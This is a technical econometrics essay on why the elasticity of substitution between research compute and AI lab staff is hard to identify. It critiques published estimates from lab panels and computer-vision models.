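Even perfect data on compute, staff, wages and prices would not determine the elasticity of substitution, σ, because nobody records how useful a chip or a researcher has become. To estimate σ, an economist has to separate the effects of the relative price, w/p, and technology, B_K/B_L, on the change in compute per researcher, K/L.

### From cost minimisation to a regression

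With the usefulness of each input included, the CES function for research effort is

F = [γ·(B_K·K)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·(B_L·L)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The lab chooses K and L to reach a given F at the lowest cost, pK + wL. At the cheapest mix, where the last dollar earns the same return on either input, the marginal product of a researcher divided by the marginal product of a unit of compute equals w/p. Differentiating F with respect to each input and taking the ratio gives

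((1−γ)/γ) · (B_L/B_K)^((σ−1)/σ) · (K/L)^(1/σ) = w/p

Solving for K/L and taking logarithms turns this into an equation that an economist can estimate:

ln(K/L) = σ·ln(γ/(1−γ)) + σ·ln(w/p) + (σ−1)·ln(B_K/B_L)

The first term is a constant, and the coefficient on the relative price is σ. The last term is unobserved, and its sign depends on whether the inputs are complements or substitutes. Suppose a new method makes each unit of compute twice as useful and does nothing for researchers. With σ = 0.5, the lab cuts its compute per researcher by 29%, because it now has plenty of experiments and needs more people to design and interpret them. With σ = 2, it doubles its compute per researcher. With σ = 1, the last term disappears and compute per researcher stays the same.

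### When prices and technology both trend

Suppose ln(w/p) rises by m a year and ln(B_K/B_L) by b a year. Then ln(K/L) rises by σ·m + (σ−1)·b. A regression that leaves out technology credits the whole rise to prices, so its estimate of the elasticity is

σ + (σ−1)·b/m

Take an imaginary lab where ln(w/p) rises by 0.35 a year, or about 42%, and ln(K/L) rises by 0.525, or about 69%. The regression gives 0.525/0.35 = 1.5. But other values of σ fit just as well if technology was biased:

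| True σ | b | What happened to technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.70 | Researchers' usefulness doubled every year relative to compute |
| 1.2 | +0.525 | Compute's usefulness rose 69% a year relative to researchers |
| 1.5 | 0 | Neutral change |
| 2 | −0.175 | Researchers' usefulness rose 19% a year relative to compute |

Every row fits every observation exactly, however long the trends continue. The data exclude only σ = 1, because a lab with a Cobb-Douglas function would have kept the shares of its spending on compute and staff constant. But the log of this lab's ratio of compute spending to staff spending rose by 0.175 a year, the difference between 0.525 and 0.35.

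The general solution for this lab is

σ − 1 = 0.175/(0.35 + b)

The denominator is the growth in the price of useful labour, w/B_L, relative to the price of useful compute, p/B_K. If useful labour became relatively more expensive and the lab moved its spending towards compute, the inputs are substitutes. If b is below −0.35, researchers improved so quickly that useful labour became relatively cheaper despite rising wages. The lab still spent a growing share of its money on compute, so the inputs are complements.

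Whether σ is above or below 1 can therefore depend on Davidson's question of whether better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples each year and coding assistants double each researcher's usefulness. If experiments get the full benefit of the better algorithms, B_K also triples, b is about 0.41 and σ is 1.23. If experiments get none of it, b is −0.69 and σ is 0.49. Reducing the compute per experiment therefore raises the ceiling on future research effort and also changes the interpretation of the past data from complements to substitutes.

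Economists had the same problem with capital and labour in the 1960s. Nerlove (1967), in *Recent Empirical Studies of the CES and Related Production Functions*, derived the trend term and the direction of the error. Assuming neutral change makes the estimate of σ too high when the inputs are complements, technology mainly augments labour, and wages rise relative to the cost of capital. Nerlove used this to explain some of the disagreement between estimates for the United States. Kravis assumed neutral change and found 0.64 for 1900 to 1957. David and van de Klundert allowed capital and labour to improve at different constant rates and found a long-run value of 0.32 for 1899 to 1960.

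### The non-identification theorem

Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that data from a single economy cannot identify the elasticity of substitution if technology can change in any way over time. Their theorem assumes that the economy has a standard production function and that each input earns its marginal product. Even if an economist observes output, inputs and payments at every date without error, another production function with a different elasticity could have generated the same observations.

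Constant returns to scale make the CES case easy to check. Let s be compute's share of costs. For any σ other than 1, calculate

B_K = (F/K)·(s/γ)^(σ/(σ−1))

B_L = (F/L)·((1−s)/(1−γ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Data on a lab's output and spending cannot determine σ if the technology levels B_K and B_L can change freely each year. Each year provides two observations, the level of output and the division of spending, which are just enough to solve for the two technology levels once σ is assumed. Assuming σ = 0.5 gives a different history of B_K and B_L than assuming σ = 2, but both histories fit the data exactly.

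Despite the theorem, σ can be identified in some cases. If technology stood still, the response of K/L to prices would reveal σ. Nerlove also shows that σ is identified if B_K and B_L each grow at a constant rate, as long as spending shares change over time and technology affects output only through the two inputs. And because the theorem covers one economy, it does not rule out estimating σ from differences between firms. Oberfield and Raval (2014), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, state that estimating σ requires movements in input prices that are independent of the bias in technology. They used US manufacturing censuses, each covering more than 180,000 plants, and compared plants at one point in time, so they did not have to assume anything about how technology changed over time. The elasticity between capital and labour was about 0.5 within plants. It was 0.7 for manufacturing as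 a whole, because higher wages also shift production towards plants that use more capital.

Nerlove's result on constant growth rates is consistent with the table above, where b is constant and σ is still undetermined, because Nerlove's economist also observes output. With constant returns, the growth of research effort is the average of the growth of useful compute and the growth of useful labour, weighted by their shares of spending. In the imaginary lab, useful compute grows faster than useful labour by 0.525 + b a year. Suppose compute's share of spending rises from 60% to 70%, which takes about two and a half years. The growth of research effort then rises by about 5 percentage points if b = 0 and σ = 1.5, but falls by nearly 2 points if b = −0.70 and σ = 0.5.

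An economist who could measure research effort accurately enough to detect a shift of a few percentage points could distinguish substitution from biased technological change. At AI labs, however, we can observe research effort only through its effect on algorithmic efficiency, A, and that effect depends on the unknown exponents of the idea production function. Plausible estimates of the growth of A range from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, so a shift of a few percentage points is far too small to detect.

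### Adding a time trend

The most common remedy is to assume that the bias grows steadily and add a time trend to the regression:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/p) + δ·t + error

Here t is the year and δ is (σ−1)·b. Oberfield and Raval summarise how US estimates of σ differ with the treatment of bias. Berndt (1976) assumed neutral change and found σ = 1, while Antràs (2004) and Klump, McAdam and Willman (2007) allowed for bias and found values from 0.5 to 0.9. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012), in *Non-Balanced Growth and Production Technology Estimation*, explain why assuming neutrality leads to an estimate of 1. Capital per worker has grown for decades while capital's and labour's shares of income have stayed fairly stable. If technology is neutral, only a Cobb-Douglas function, where σ = 1, can produce that combination.

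Once the regression includes a trend, the steady rise in the relative price w/p no longer helps to estimate σ. Only years when w/p was above or below its trend do. The imaginary lab has no such years, so the method cannot estimate σ there. Real compute prices are less regular, and the rise in rental rates in autumn 2026 is the kind of departure the method relies on.

Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, object that using a time trend to handle the problem of unobserved technology "simply assumes it away". By the 1978 theorem, an economist can't test whether the bias followed the assumed path without already knowing σ. The trend also controls only for the steady part of the bias. If ln(B_K/B_L) is typically c above its trend when ln(w/p) is 1 above its own, the regression gives σ + (σ−1)·c.

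Suppose chip rents jump in the same year that coding assistants improve unusually fast. Both w/p and B_K/B_L fall below trend, so c is positive. With c = 0.5, the estimated σ is 0.25 if the true value is 0.5, and 1.75 if the true value is 1.5. In a series of seven or eight years, one such coincidence can badly distort the estimate, and the problem becomes systematic if labs direct their innovation in response to prices.

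Grossman and Oberfield also worry that the trend removes the long-run response that economists most want to measure. Firms usually adjust more to a permanent price change than to a temporary one. A lab with three-year chip contracts and a large research team will hardly change its mix because chip rents are high for six months. If the data contain only temporary movements around the trend, the regression may find that compute and researchers are complements even though the lab would substitute freely between them over five years, and forecasts of automated research depend on that longer response.

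Economists can keep the long-run movement in the data by comparing total changes over long periods, but they then need another assumption about technology. In an example Grossman and Oberfield discuss, Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) compared long-run changes in the price of investment goods across countries and found an elasticity of substitution above 1, assuming that technology either augmented only labour or was neutral. Glover and Short (2020) used similar methods but selected the data differently or adjusted for real interest rates, and found an elasticity slightly below 1.

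### Estimating a normalised system

A more ambitious approach uses data on output in addition to input prices. Klump, McAdam and Willman (2004), in *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US*, jointly estimated the production function and two conditions that link the payment to each input with its marginal product, using the same σ in all three equations. They also replaced the straight-line trend with a flexible curve that lets each input's technology improve at a constant, slowing or accelerating rate. They estimated σ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for the United States from 1953 to 1998.

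They normalised the system by dividing each variable by its value at a baseline point, usually the sample average. In an ordinary CES function, the weight γ depends on the units of K and L, and its meaning changes with σ. After normalisation, γ is capital's share of income at the baseline, so an economist can take it from the accounts instead of estimating it.

Simulations support this approach under favourable conditions. Leon-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, found that joint estimation works better than single-equation estimation, especially with normalisation. Their 2012 paper used a similar design to test what happens when the economist assumes the wrong kind of technological change. They simulated 50-year economies with σ set to 0.5, 0.9 or 1.3. Capital, labour and the two technologies grew along steady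 trends, and wages and the cost of capital equalled marginal products, all with random shocks. For each combination of settings, they drew 5,000 histories and estimated σ from each.

The estimates were accurate when the estimating equations assumed the right form of technological change. With a true σ of 0.5 and separate growth rates for the two technologies, they clustered tightly around 0.5. They could be far off when the equations restricted technological change to be neutral, purely labour-augmenting or purely capital-augmenting. Across these specifications, the median estimate ranged from 0.52 to 1.07 when the true σ was 0.5, and from 0.85 to 1.53 when it was 1.3. An economist who imposed the wrong restriction could therefore mistake complements for substitutes, or the reverse.

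Two features of the design made estimation easier than it is with real data. First, the artificial technologies followed steady trends with random noise, so the general specification was correct. Second, León-Ledesma and colleagues started the search for the best-fitting parameters at the true values so that they could compare specifications fairly. This made the search less likely to settle on a wrong answer than one that starts from a guess. Even so, when σ was 0.9 or 1.3, some estimates clustered around a second peak near 1. Oberfield and Raval interpret the 2010 simulations as showing that the true σ is hard to recover even when the assumptions about technology hold.

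False peaks are a serious problem in practice. In *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*, Stewart and Li applied the system to Canadian data for 1961 to 2012, a consistent set of accounts from a single statistical agency. The likelihood, which measures how well each set of parameters explains the data, had four peaks of almost equal height, at σ = 0.92, 1.03, 1.18 and 2.22. The highest was at 2.22, but when they fixed capital's baseline share at 0.377, almost exactly the unrestricted model's estimate, the highest was at 1.03. Such a small change should not more than halve the estimate of σ, so the Canadian data evidently contain very little information about it.

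Part of the reason is that the system contains a division by 1 − σ, which breaks down at σ = 1 and creates peaks in the likelihood nearby. Stewart (2018), in *Normalized CES supply systems*, largely reproduced the US results that Klump and colleagues published in 2007, but warned that peaks near 1 are often spurious. An analyst using this method should therefore plot the likelihood over a wide range of σ, since another value can fit equally well even when a single estimate has a small standard error.

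The US results look firmer. León-Ledesma and colleagues (2012) estimated the system on data for 1952 to 2009 and obtained values of σ from about 0.4 to 0.7, depending on the statistical method. Labour-augmenting technology grew by about 2% a year and capital-augmenting technology by about 0.4%. When they imposed neutral change on the same data, the estimate of σ was indistinguishable from 1, as in their simulations. The specification that allowed biased change fitted significantly better, but both specifications assume steady trends, so the comparison cannot test whether the bias was steady.

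Choices of method also account for much of the spread in the wider literature. In *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues collected 3,186 estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 121 studies, with an average of 0.9. After correcting for publication bias, the use of cross-country variation and the omission of the condition that links capital's payment to its marginal product, they put the average at 0.3. This elasticity is weak evidence about research compute and research staff, but the size of the correction shows that a raw average of published estimates deserves little weight.

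The full system is hard to apply to AI labs. Its separate equations for wages and the cost of capital compare what each input is paid with the value of what it produces, but in a lab the inputs produce research effort, which has no market price. Dividing one equation by the other removes the need for that price, but leaves the single regression that the system was meant to improve on. The production function also needs a yearly measure of each lab's output, which does not exist. Finally, the simulations had 50 years of data, while even the older labs have only about a decade at anything like their present scale.

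### Year effects and firm trends in a panel of labs

A panel offers another way to deal with bias. If every lab's technology has the same bias in a given year, a year fixed effect removes it, whether it grows steadily, jumps or reverses. The economist then doesn't have to assume a shape. With i for the lab and t for the year, and with the same compute price for everyone, the regression is

ln(K/L)_it = firm effect_i + year effect_t + σ·(ln w_it − ln p_t) + error_it

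The price of compute, p_t, is the same for every lab, so the year effect absorbs it along with the shared bias. The fall in that price, by far the largest price movement in AI research, then contributes nothing to the estimate of σ, which depends entirely on how wage changes differed between labs. If the analyst also uses one industry-wide wage, the year effect absorbs that too, and σ cannot be estimated.

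Suppose ln(w/p) rises by 0.35 a year for seven years, and wages at individual labs typically differ by 10% from what firm and year averages would predict. The common trend has a variance of 0.49, and the wage differences have one of about 0.01. Year effects therefore discard about 98% of the variation in ln(w/p). Errors in headcounts and in the valuation of share grants could easily be as large as the true differences that make up the remaining 2%.

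Year effects can matter less where prices vary widely within a year. Nerlove reports Maddala's estimates for US bituminous coal mining, from census years between 1919 and 1954. The pooled estimate of σ was 1.12 with separate intercepts for each year and 1.21 without them. Maddala's estimates from single years ranged from 1.04 to 1.34. With a single year of data on four AI labs and one compute price, an economist would have only four wages from which to estimate σ.

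Wage differences between labs also partly reflect the quality of the researchers. Suppose one lab pays 20% more because its researchers are 20% more productive. A unit of useful labour costs the same there as elsewhere, so the lab gives each unit the same amount of compute, which means 20% more compute per researcher. Wages and compute per researcher are both 20% higher, so the estimated elasticity is 1 whatever the true σ. If half the variance in wages reflects quality and the other half reflects genuine differences in the cost of labour, a true σ of 0.5 is estimated as 0.75. An analyst can avoid this error by measuring staff in units of equal quality. But if the only evidence on quality is each lab's own pay, the adjustment also removes the wage differences needed to estimate σ.

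Labs do not all pay the same price for compute. Year effects would not absorb these differences, which could be very informative. But if an analyst assigns every lab the same published rental rate, the price series omits the differences, and their effect on K/L ends up in the error term. If labs with cheap compute also tend to pay high wages, the estimate of σ will be too high, because the regression attributes to wages the compute purchases that cheap chips encouraged.

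The remaining problem is that the bias may differ between labs. One lab may automate its researchers' work sooner, while another may concentrate on getting more experiments out of each chip. Adding a separate time trend for each firm removes any such difference that grows steadily, but it also removes steady differences in wage growth. If one lab raises pay 10% a year faster than its rivals for five years, its gradual response would be the panel's best evidence on long-run substitution, and the firm trend discards most of it. The remaining variation is mostly temporary, such as a single year's bidding war for staff, so the estimate again describes a short-run response.

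Four labs observed for seven years provide 28 observations, from which the regression must estimate 14 coefficients: four firm intercepts, six year effects, three firm trends (the year effects already cover the fourth) and σ. An analyst could replace the year effects with one straight-line trend for all labs. The estimate could then use the ups and downs of the compute price, but the analyst would again have to assume a shape for the bias. Because all the labs face the same compute price, the panel would contain only seven observations of it, however many labs the analyst added.

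## Direct estimates of substitution between compute and staff

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimates of the elasticity of substitution, σ, from AI labs' own inputs and prices. Their estimates imply that compute and staff are strong substitutes in one specification and almost perfect complements in the other. Both specifications include firm fixed effects but no year effects or time trend, so the estimates depend heavily on the long fall in the price of compute.

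### The panel

Whitfill and Wu list their coverage as DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. That makes 25 firm-years, but the main regressions have 27 observations. The extra two are probably OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, the years in which those companies started. This fits the smaller samples. The sample from 2020 onwards has 16 observations instead of 15, while DeepMind has the expected 11 and leaving out 2024 removes the expected four.

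Whitfill and Wu measure staff using PitchBook's total headcounts. For 13 firm-years, about half of the panel, they calculate the average wage by dividing total spending on staff by headcount. The spending figures come from DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, when it was a non-profit. For the rest of the panel, they take the salary of a mid-level research scientist from job postings, news reports and salary websites, and assume that salary is 40% of total pay.

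The price of compute is the rental rate at each lab's cloud provider, divided by the number of operations the chip performs in an hour. This takes some guesswork about which chips each lab used. A lab's training compute for a given year is the total for the models it released that year, counting only those in Epoch AI's list of notable models. If a lab released no major model in a year, the previous year's figure carries over.

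The panel does not measure research compute. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every lab in every year. They call the resulting estimate their coarsest variable.

### Two specifications, two answers

The compute specification regresses ln(K/L) on ln(w/p), assuming neutral technological change, and gives σ = 2.58. With equal weights on the inputs, this value implies that increasing staff a hundredfold while holding compute fixed would raise research effort about 35-fold.

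The frontier-experiments specification replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run. Write T for the compute that goes into training the lab's released models. The number of experiments is E = x·K/T, where x reflects how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If runs a thousandth of the frontier size are informative enough, x is 1,000. Research effort is then F(E, L), and the regression becomes

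ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/p) + (1−σ)·ln T

As long as x doesn't change, it affects only the constant. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is well within sampling error of zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the lab also runs more experiments.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both regressions on smaller samples and with a different price of compute. Standard errors are in brackets.

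| Sample or change | Observations | σ, compute specification | σ, frontier-experiments specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Adjusted compute price | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

Most of these standard errors allow for correlation within each firm, but this correction works poorly with four firms. When Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in the data, the standard errors of the main estimates rose to 0.66 and 0.42. Using local wages as an instrument for the relative price barely changed the results.

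The estimates hardly move in the DeepMind row, where nearly all the wages come from the company's accounts, which suggests that imputing wages doesn't distort the results much. The estimate for the sample from 2020 onwards is 1.49, less than one standard error above 1, so the recent data alone don't establish that the inputs are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu describe the results with adjusted prices as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 and 2.58 are on opposite sides of 1.

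### The same function with a different trend

The two specifications have the same production function and differ only in what they assume about technology. Since E = (x/T)·K, the frontier-experiments specification sets the usefulness of a unit of compute, B_K, to x/T and holds B_L constant. If training runs grow tenfold, each unit of research compute becomes a tenth as useful. Putting B_K = x/T into the general equation for ln(K/L) gives the regression above.

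The gap between 2.58 and −0.10 is therefore an example of the omitted-trend problem. If the frontier-experiments specification is correct, the compute specification omits (1−σ)·ln T, and training compute rose along with w/p throughout the period. If σ is really 0 and ln T grows 2.6 times as fast as ln(w/p), the compute specification gives an estimate of 2.6, so perfect complements with fast-growing training runs would look the same as strong substitutes with neutral technology.

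Whitfill and Wu explain the contrast by which price is compared with wages. Labs shifted their spending towards compute over the decade. The price of compute fell relative to wages, so this shift suggests that compute and staff are substitutes. But the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose relative to wages, because experiments grew faster than compute got cheaper. Measured by that price, the same shift suggests that they are complements. The spending data cannot show which price matters to researchers when they plan their work.

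Whitfill and Wu propose a test of the compute specification. If it were correct, controlling for training compute should leave the coefficient on w/p unchanged, but the coefficient collapses. They also point out that the compute specification has better data behind it. However, the test fails for a reason unrelated to how labs do research.

### What the one-third ratio does

Because K is always T/3 in the panel, the variable that the regression has to explain is

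ln(K/L) = ln T − ln 3 − ln L

In the frontier-experiments specification, ln T appears on both sides of the regression, so only headcount is left to explain. The coefficient on w/p is then exactly minus the response of headcount to w/p with training compute held fixed. An estimate of −0.10 means that a lab's headcount was about 0.1% higher when w/p was 1% higher and training compute was the same. The estimate provides no independent information about research compute.

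This construction also partly explains why the regression accounts for 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98). If headcount moved at random and the variance of ln T were 20 times that of ln L, R² would still be about 0.95, even though the regressors would explain nothing about headcount.

The collapse of the coefficient is not evidence against the compute specification either. Once training compute is added to the regression, anything other than w/p that moves it, including measurement error, appears on both sides of the equation. Suppose the compute specification is exactly right and σ = 2, headcount rises by 0.5% for each 1% rise in w/p, and the other influences on compute have three times the variance of the other influences on headcount. Adding training compute then cuts the estimate from 2 to 0.125.

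Whitfill and Wu acknowledge part of the problem in a footnote, where they warn that the "frontier experiments estimate could be badly wrong", because assuming a constant ratio of research to training compute implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

Their model also contains a restriction that they do not use. The coefficient on ln T should equal 1−σ, but they estimate it freely and report only the coefficient on w/p. With the number of experiments constant, imposing the restriction reduces the model to

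ln L = constant + σ·ln(p·T/w)

Here p·T/w is the cost of a frontier training run, measured in annual salaries. Both that cost and headcount rose over the decade. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, cite the 2025 paper for headcount growth of two to three times a year at OpenAI and Anthropic from 2022 to 2024. Because both rose, the restricted model would give a positive σ. If the cost of a frontier run quadrupled while headcount doubled, σ would be 0.5. The inputs would still be complements, but extra researchers would have some value.

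Even that number depends on the missing series. If the number of experiments at the lab had halved while the cost of a run quadrupled and headcount doubled, experiments per researcher would have fallen to a quarter and σ would be 1. If experiments had doubled along with headcount, σ would be 0. The estimate could therefore fall anywhere from perfect complements (σ = 0) to Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), depending on how the ratio of research to training compute changed, and that ratio is fixed by assumption in the panel. Davidson claims in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that training runs outgrew the supply of compute. If that also holds within individual labs, it would point to the higher values of σ.

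Cunningham and colleagues no longer commit to a functional form. They write that "it is not obvious what this function looks like", because it depends on how human researchers and AI systems differ. They recommend measuring how strongly research responds to AI capabilities today, which does not require knowing σ. This measurement is enough to judge whether progress is accelerating now, but forecasting the effect of a hundredfold increase in AI labour still requires an assumption about the function's shape.

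### Objections to the data and the cost-minimising lab

After Whitfill and Wu posted an early version of the paper, one reader objected that its compute figures were far too low. The method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost roughly $30 million. OpenAI reportedly spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024.

The reply was that a constant error does not bias the estimate of σ. If true research compute is q times the recorded figure, ln q goes into the intercept, and the estimate is unaffected as long as q is unrelated to w/p. This is correct, but the condition is hard to meet over a decade in which nearly everything trended upwards. If q grew by 10% a year while w/p rose by 40% a year, the compute specification would understate σ by about 0.28. Labs have become more secretive about their models, so a public list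 probably misses more of their compute now than in 2016. Denain and Wu's split of OpenAI's 2024 spending also suggests that the one-third ratio is much too low if training means only final runs.

Another objection was to the assumption that labs minimise costs. The reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its research output by 1.5, and doubling its chips by only 1.18. These guesses imply output elasticities of about 0.58 for researchers and 0.24 for chips. A cost-minimising lab would then spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The reader put the actual ratio at 0.28, about a ninth of that, and concluded that one of the model's assumptions must be wrong.

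Better spending figures shrink the gap to about 3.5-fold. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, a ratio of 0.7. The remaining gap could mean that the guesses about marginal products are wrong, since they were one person's intuition. But the reader also listed reasons why the recorded prices might not be the ones labs respond to. Investors such as Amazon supplied compute as part of larger deals, employees hold shares whose value rose enormously, and a lab that doubles its staff every year may be limited by how many newcomers it can train and manage, whatever it pays them.

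The reply conceded that costs may not be proportional to quantities and that this would bias the estimate. If the hidden cost of hiring was always 50% of the wage, the firm's intercept would absorb it. But if it rose as a share of the wage when labs expanded quickly after 2021, the true relative price of staff rose faster than the recorded one. Labs would then have bought extra compute in response to the hidden cost, and the regression would attribute those purchases to w/p and overstate σ.

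### Letting better algorithms make compute more useful

Davidson's argument that better algorithms make experiments cheaper also affects the estimates. If algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplies research compute, the compute specification understates how quickly useful compute became cheaper. The authors accepted this point in the online discussion and re-estimated σ with A doubling every eight months. They got 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10, as shown in the adjusted-price row of the table above.

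That result appears to contain a mistake. When A multiplies compute, the lab uses A·K units of useful compute at a price of p/A each, so the regression should be

ln(A·K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w·A/p)

The re-estimate includes A in the price on the right side of the equation but not in the quantity on the left. As a result, its coefficient on ln A is σ, when it should be σ−1 according to the general equation.

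The size of the error follows from the published numbers if the series grew at steady rates. An eight-month doubling time means that ln A rises by 1.04 a year. For the same data to give 2.58 without the adjustment and 0.89 with it, ln(w/p) must have risen by about 0.55 a year and ln(K/L) by about 1.42. The corrected estimate is

(1.42 + 1.04)/(0.55 + 1.04) ≈ 1.5

If A grew tenfold a year, the estimate of σ would be about 1.3. These figures are approximate because the real series did not grow steadily. But σ stays above 1, because labs moved their spending towards compute and this adjustment makes useful compute even cheaper relative to staff. Faster algorithmic progress brings the estimate closer to 1 but cannot take it below 1. The one estimate below 1 in the compute column therefore doesn't support complementarity.

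Algorithmic efficiency, A, cancels out of the frontier-experiments specification because better algorithms make research compute and training compute more effective by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged. This holds only if experiments have to grow with the lab's largest model, an assumption Davidson disputes.

### Evidence from published machine-learning research

Another way to estimate σ is to relate research output directly to its inputs, without using prices. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, did this for two computer-vision tasks, image classification and object detection. Their data cover 151 deep-learning models published from 2012 to 2021, of which 136 enter the pooled regression. Compute varies by more than four orders of magnitude, much more than the capital-labour ratio does in most studies of other industries.

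They measured each model's progress against the baselines that researchers were using at the time. They defined the level of technology as the odds of a correct answer, P/(1−P), where P is accuracy. If the baseline gets 80% right and the new model 84%, the odds rise from 4 to 5.25, a gain of about 31%. On this scale, removing errors still counts as progress when accuracy is already high.

To measure the researchers' contribution, Besiroglu and colleagues trained a neural network on 49,251 machine-learning papers. The network reduces the publication records of a paper's authors to a single number, then uses it to predict the paper's citations and the standing of the journal or conference that publishes it. On papers kept out of training, this number accounted for more than 55% of the variation in these outcomes, roughly four to five times as much as simple measures such as earlier citations.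 They used the number as their measure of the human capital behind each model.

They then regressed the logarithm of progress on the logarithms of compute and human capital, mostly comparing models from the same year:

| Task | Models | Elasticity to compute | Elasticity to human capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 | 0.11 to 0.14 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Object detection | 40 | about 0.25 | 0.32 to 0.35 |
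| Both, pooled | 136 | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.28 to 0.30 |

The ranges come from regressions with and without an additional trend. Results were similar when the models were grouped into periods of 6 or 18 months instead of a year, and when a few models were repeatedly left out. If σ is 1, these elasticities imply that a cost-minimising research team would spend 29% to 44% of its budget on compute. That is well below the shares of more than 70% in the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, though vision research in the 2010s differed from building large language models.

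To test whether σ is 1, Besiroglu and colleagues added a term for the squared difference between the logarithms of human capital and compute. If the inputs are complements, a project with a lot of compute and little talent, or the reverse, should make less progress than the separate elasticities predict, so the coefficient on this term should be negative. Across 10,000 resampled datasets, the estimates of σ clustered tightly around 1, and slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data.

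The formula that converts this coefficient into σ assumes that the two elasticities add up to 1. The published elasticities add up to 0.6 or less, and correcting for this would bring the estimates of σ even closer to 1. The formula is also an approximation that works best when σ is near 1. If σ is far from 1, the formula could give the wrong distance, but it should still show whether σ is above or below 1.

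A bigger problem is that the compute figure covers only each model's final training run and leaves out the trial runs before it. If trial runs always used the same multiple of the final run's compute, leaving them out would not affect the elasticities, and Besiroglu and colleagues expect variation in that multiple to lower the estimated effect of compute. But a larger final run also improves accuracy without any new idea. Their measure of technology includes this gain, whereas A would not change. Their σ therefore measures how well a bigger training run can make up for less talent, which is different from the choice between hiring a researcher and running more experiments.

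Human capital has no natural unit either. Squaring the neural network's index would keep every team in the same order, and the squared index would still predict citations, through a different curve, but the elasticity to human capital would halve. Estimating σ requires knowing how much more input one team has than another, not just which team has more. Finally, models from papers that report their compute may use that compute unusually well, which would exaggerate the return to compute.

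### The argument from past input ratios

A cruder argument uses only the growth of the two inputs, without a regression. By one rough estimate, compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, when the image classifier AlexNet set off the deep-learning boom, while frontier research staff has grown by three or four. Compute per researcher has therefore risen at least 10,000-fold. If σ were well below 1, either compute or staff should have been a hard bottleneck at one end of that range.

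Suppose research effort has an elasticity of 0.5 to both compute and staff today, and the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is 0.7. With 10,000 times less compute per researcher in 2012, the elasticity to staff would have been 0.02, so doubling the number of researchers would have raised research effort by about 1%. Compute's share of research spending would have fallen from 98% then to 50% today. Neither result fits the history well, since researchers were valuable in 2012 and compute's share rose in Whitfill and Wu's panel. With σ = 0.9, the elasticity to staff in 2012 would have been 0.26, which is much easier to believe. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers values of σ between 0.83 and 1 the most likely.

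The price of compute also fell by orders of magnitude, so a large change in the ratio of inputs is not evidence by itself. Labs shift toward whatever gets cheaper unless the inputs are perfect complements. The argument still holds because it uses spending shares, which already take prices into account. But it assumes neutral technological change, which defenders of a low σ reject.

They answer that the relevant input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which has hardly grown and may have shrunk. Staff may have grown 100-fold over the decade, or perhaps 10-fold after allowing for duplicated work and lower average ability. If σ is 0.7, and staff grew 10-fold while the number of experiments stayed constant, the elasticity to staff would have fallen from about 0.73 to 0.5. Experiments would have become scarcer relative to researchers without becoming a hard limit, and labs would have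 had to keep spending more on compute to run the same number. The history then fits a σ of 0.7 well.

It fits a σ near zero much less well. A lab with today's compute but researchers who work ten times more slowly could still use extra compute to search automatically through many model designs, or to run every test at a larger scale. If compute and staff were almost perfect complements, extra compute would be practically worthless to this lab, because it would already have far more experiments than it could use.

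## When inputs respond to unobserved productivity

Besiroglu and colleagues' regression on computer-vision models compares projects with different amounts of compute and talent, but nobody assigned those inputs at random. A team with a promising idea asks for more chips and often gets them. It then makes more progress, partly because of the chips and partly because of the idea. The idea isn't in the data, so the estimated effect of compute includes the effect of the idea.

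Economists call this problem simultaneity, or transmission bias, because firms' productivity affects the inputs they choose. *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators* (Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer, 2015) traces it to a 1944 paper by Marschak and Andrews.

### How large the bias can be

Let y be the logarithm of a lab's progress in a year and k the logarithm of its research compute:

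y = β·k + ω + ε

Here ω is productivity that the lab knows about when it chooses its inputs but the economist can't observe, such as a promising idea. The last term, ε, covers later surprises and errors in measuring progress. Suppose the lab chooses k = ω + z, where z is everything else that affects its compute, such as a cheap cloud contract. If ω and z are independent, an ordinary regression gives

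β + Var(ω)/(Var(ω) + Var(z))

With equal variances, the regression overstates the coefficient by 0.5, so a true β of 0.4 appears as 0.9. More observations of the same kind don't reduce this bias.

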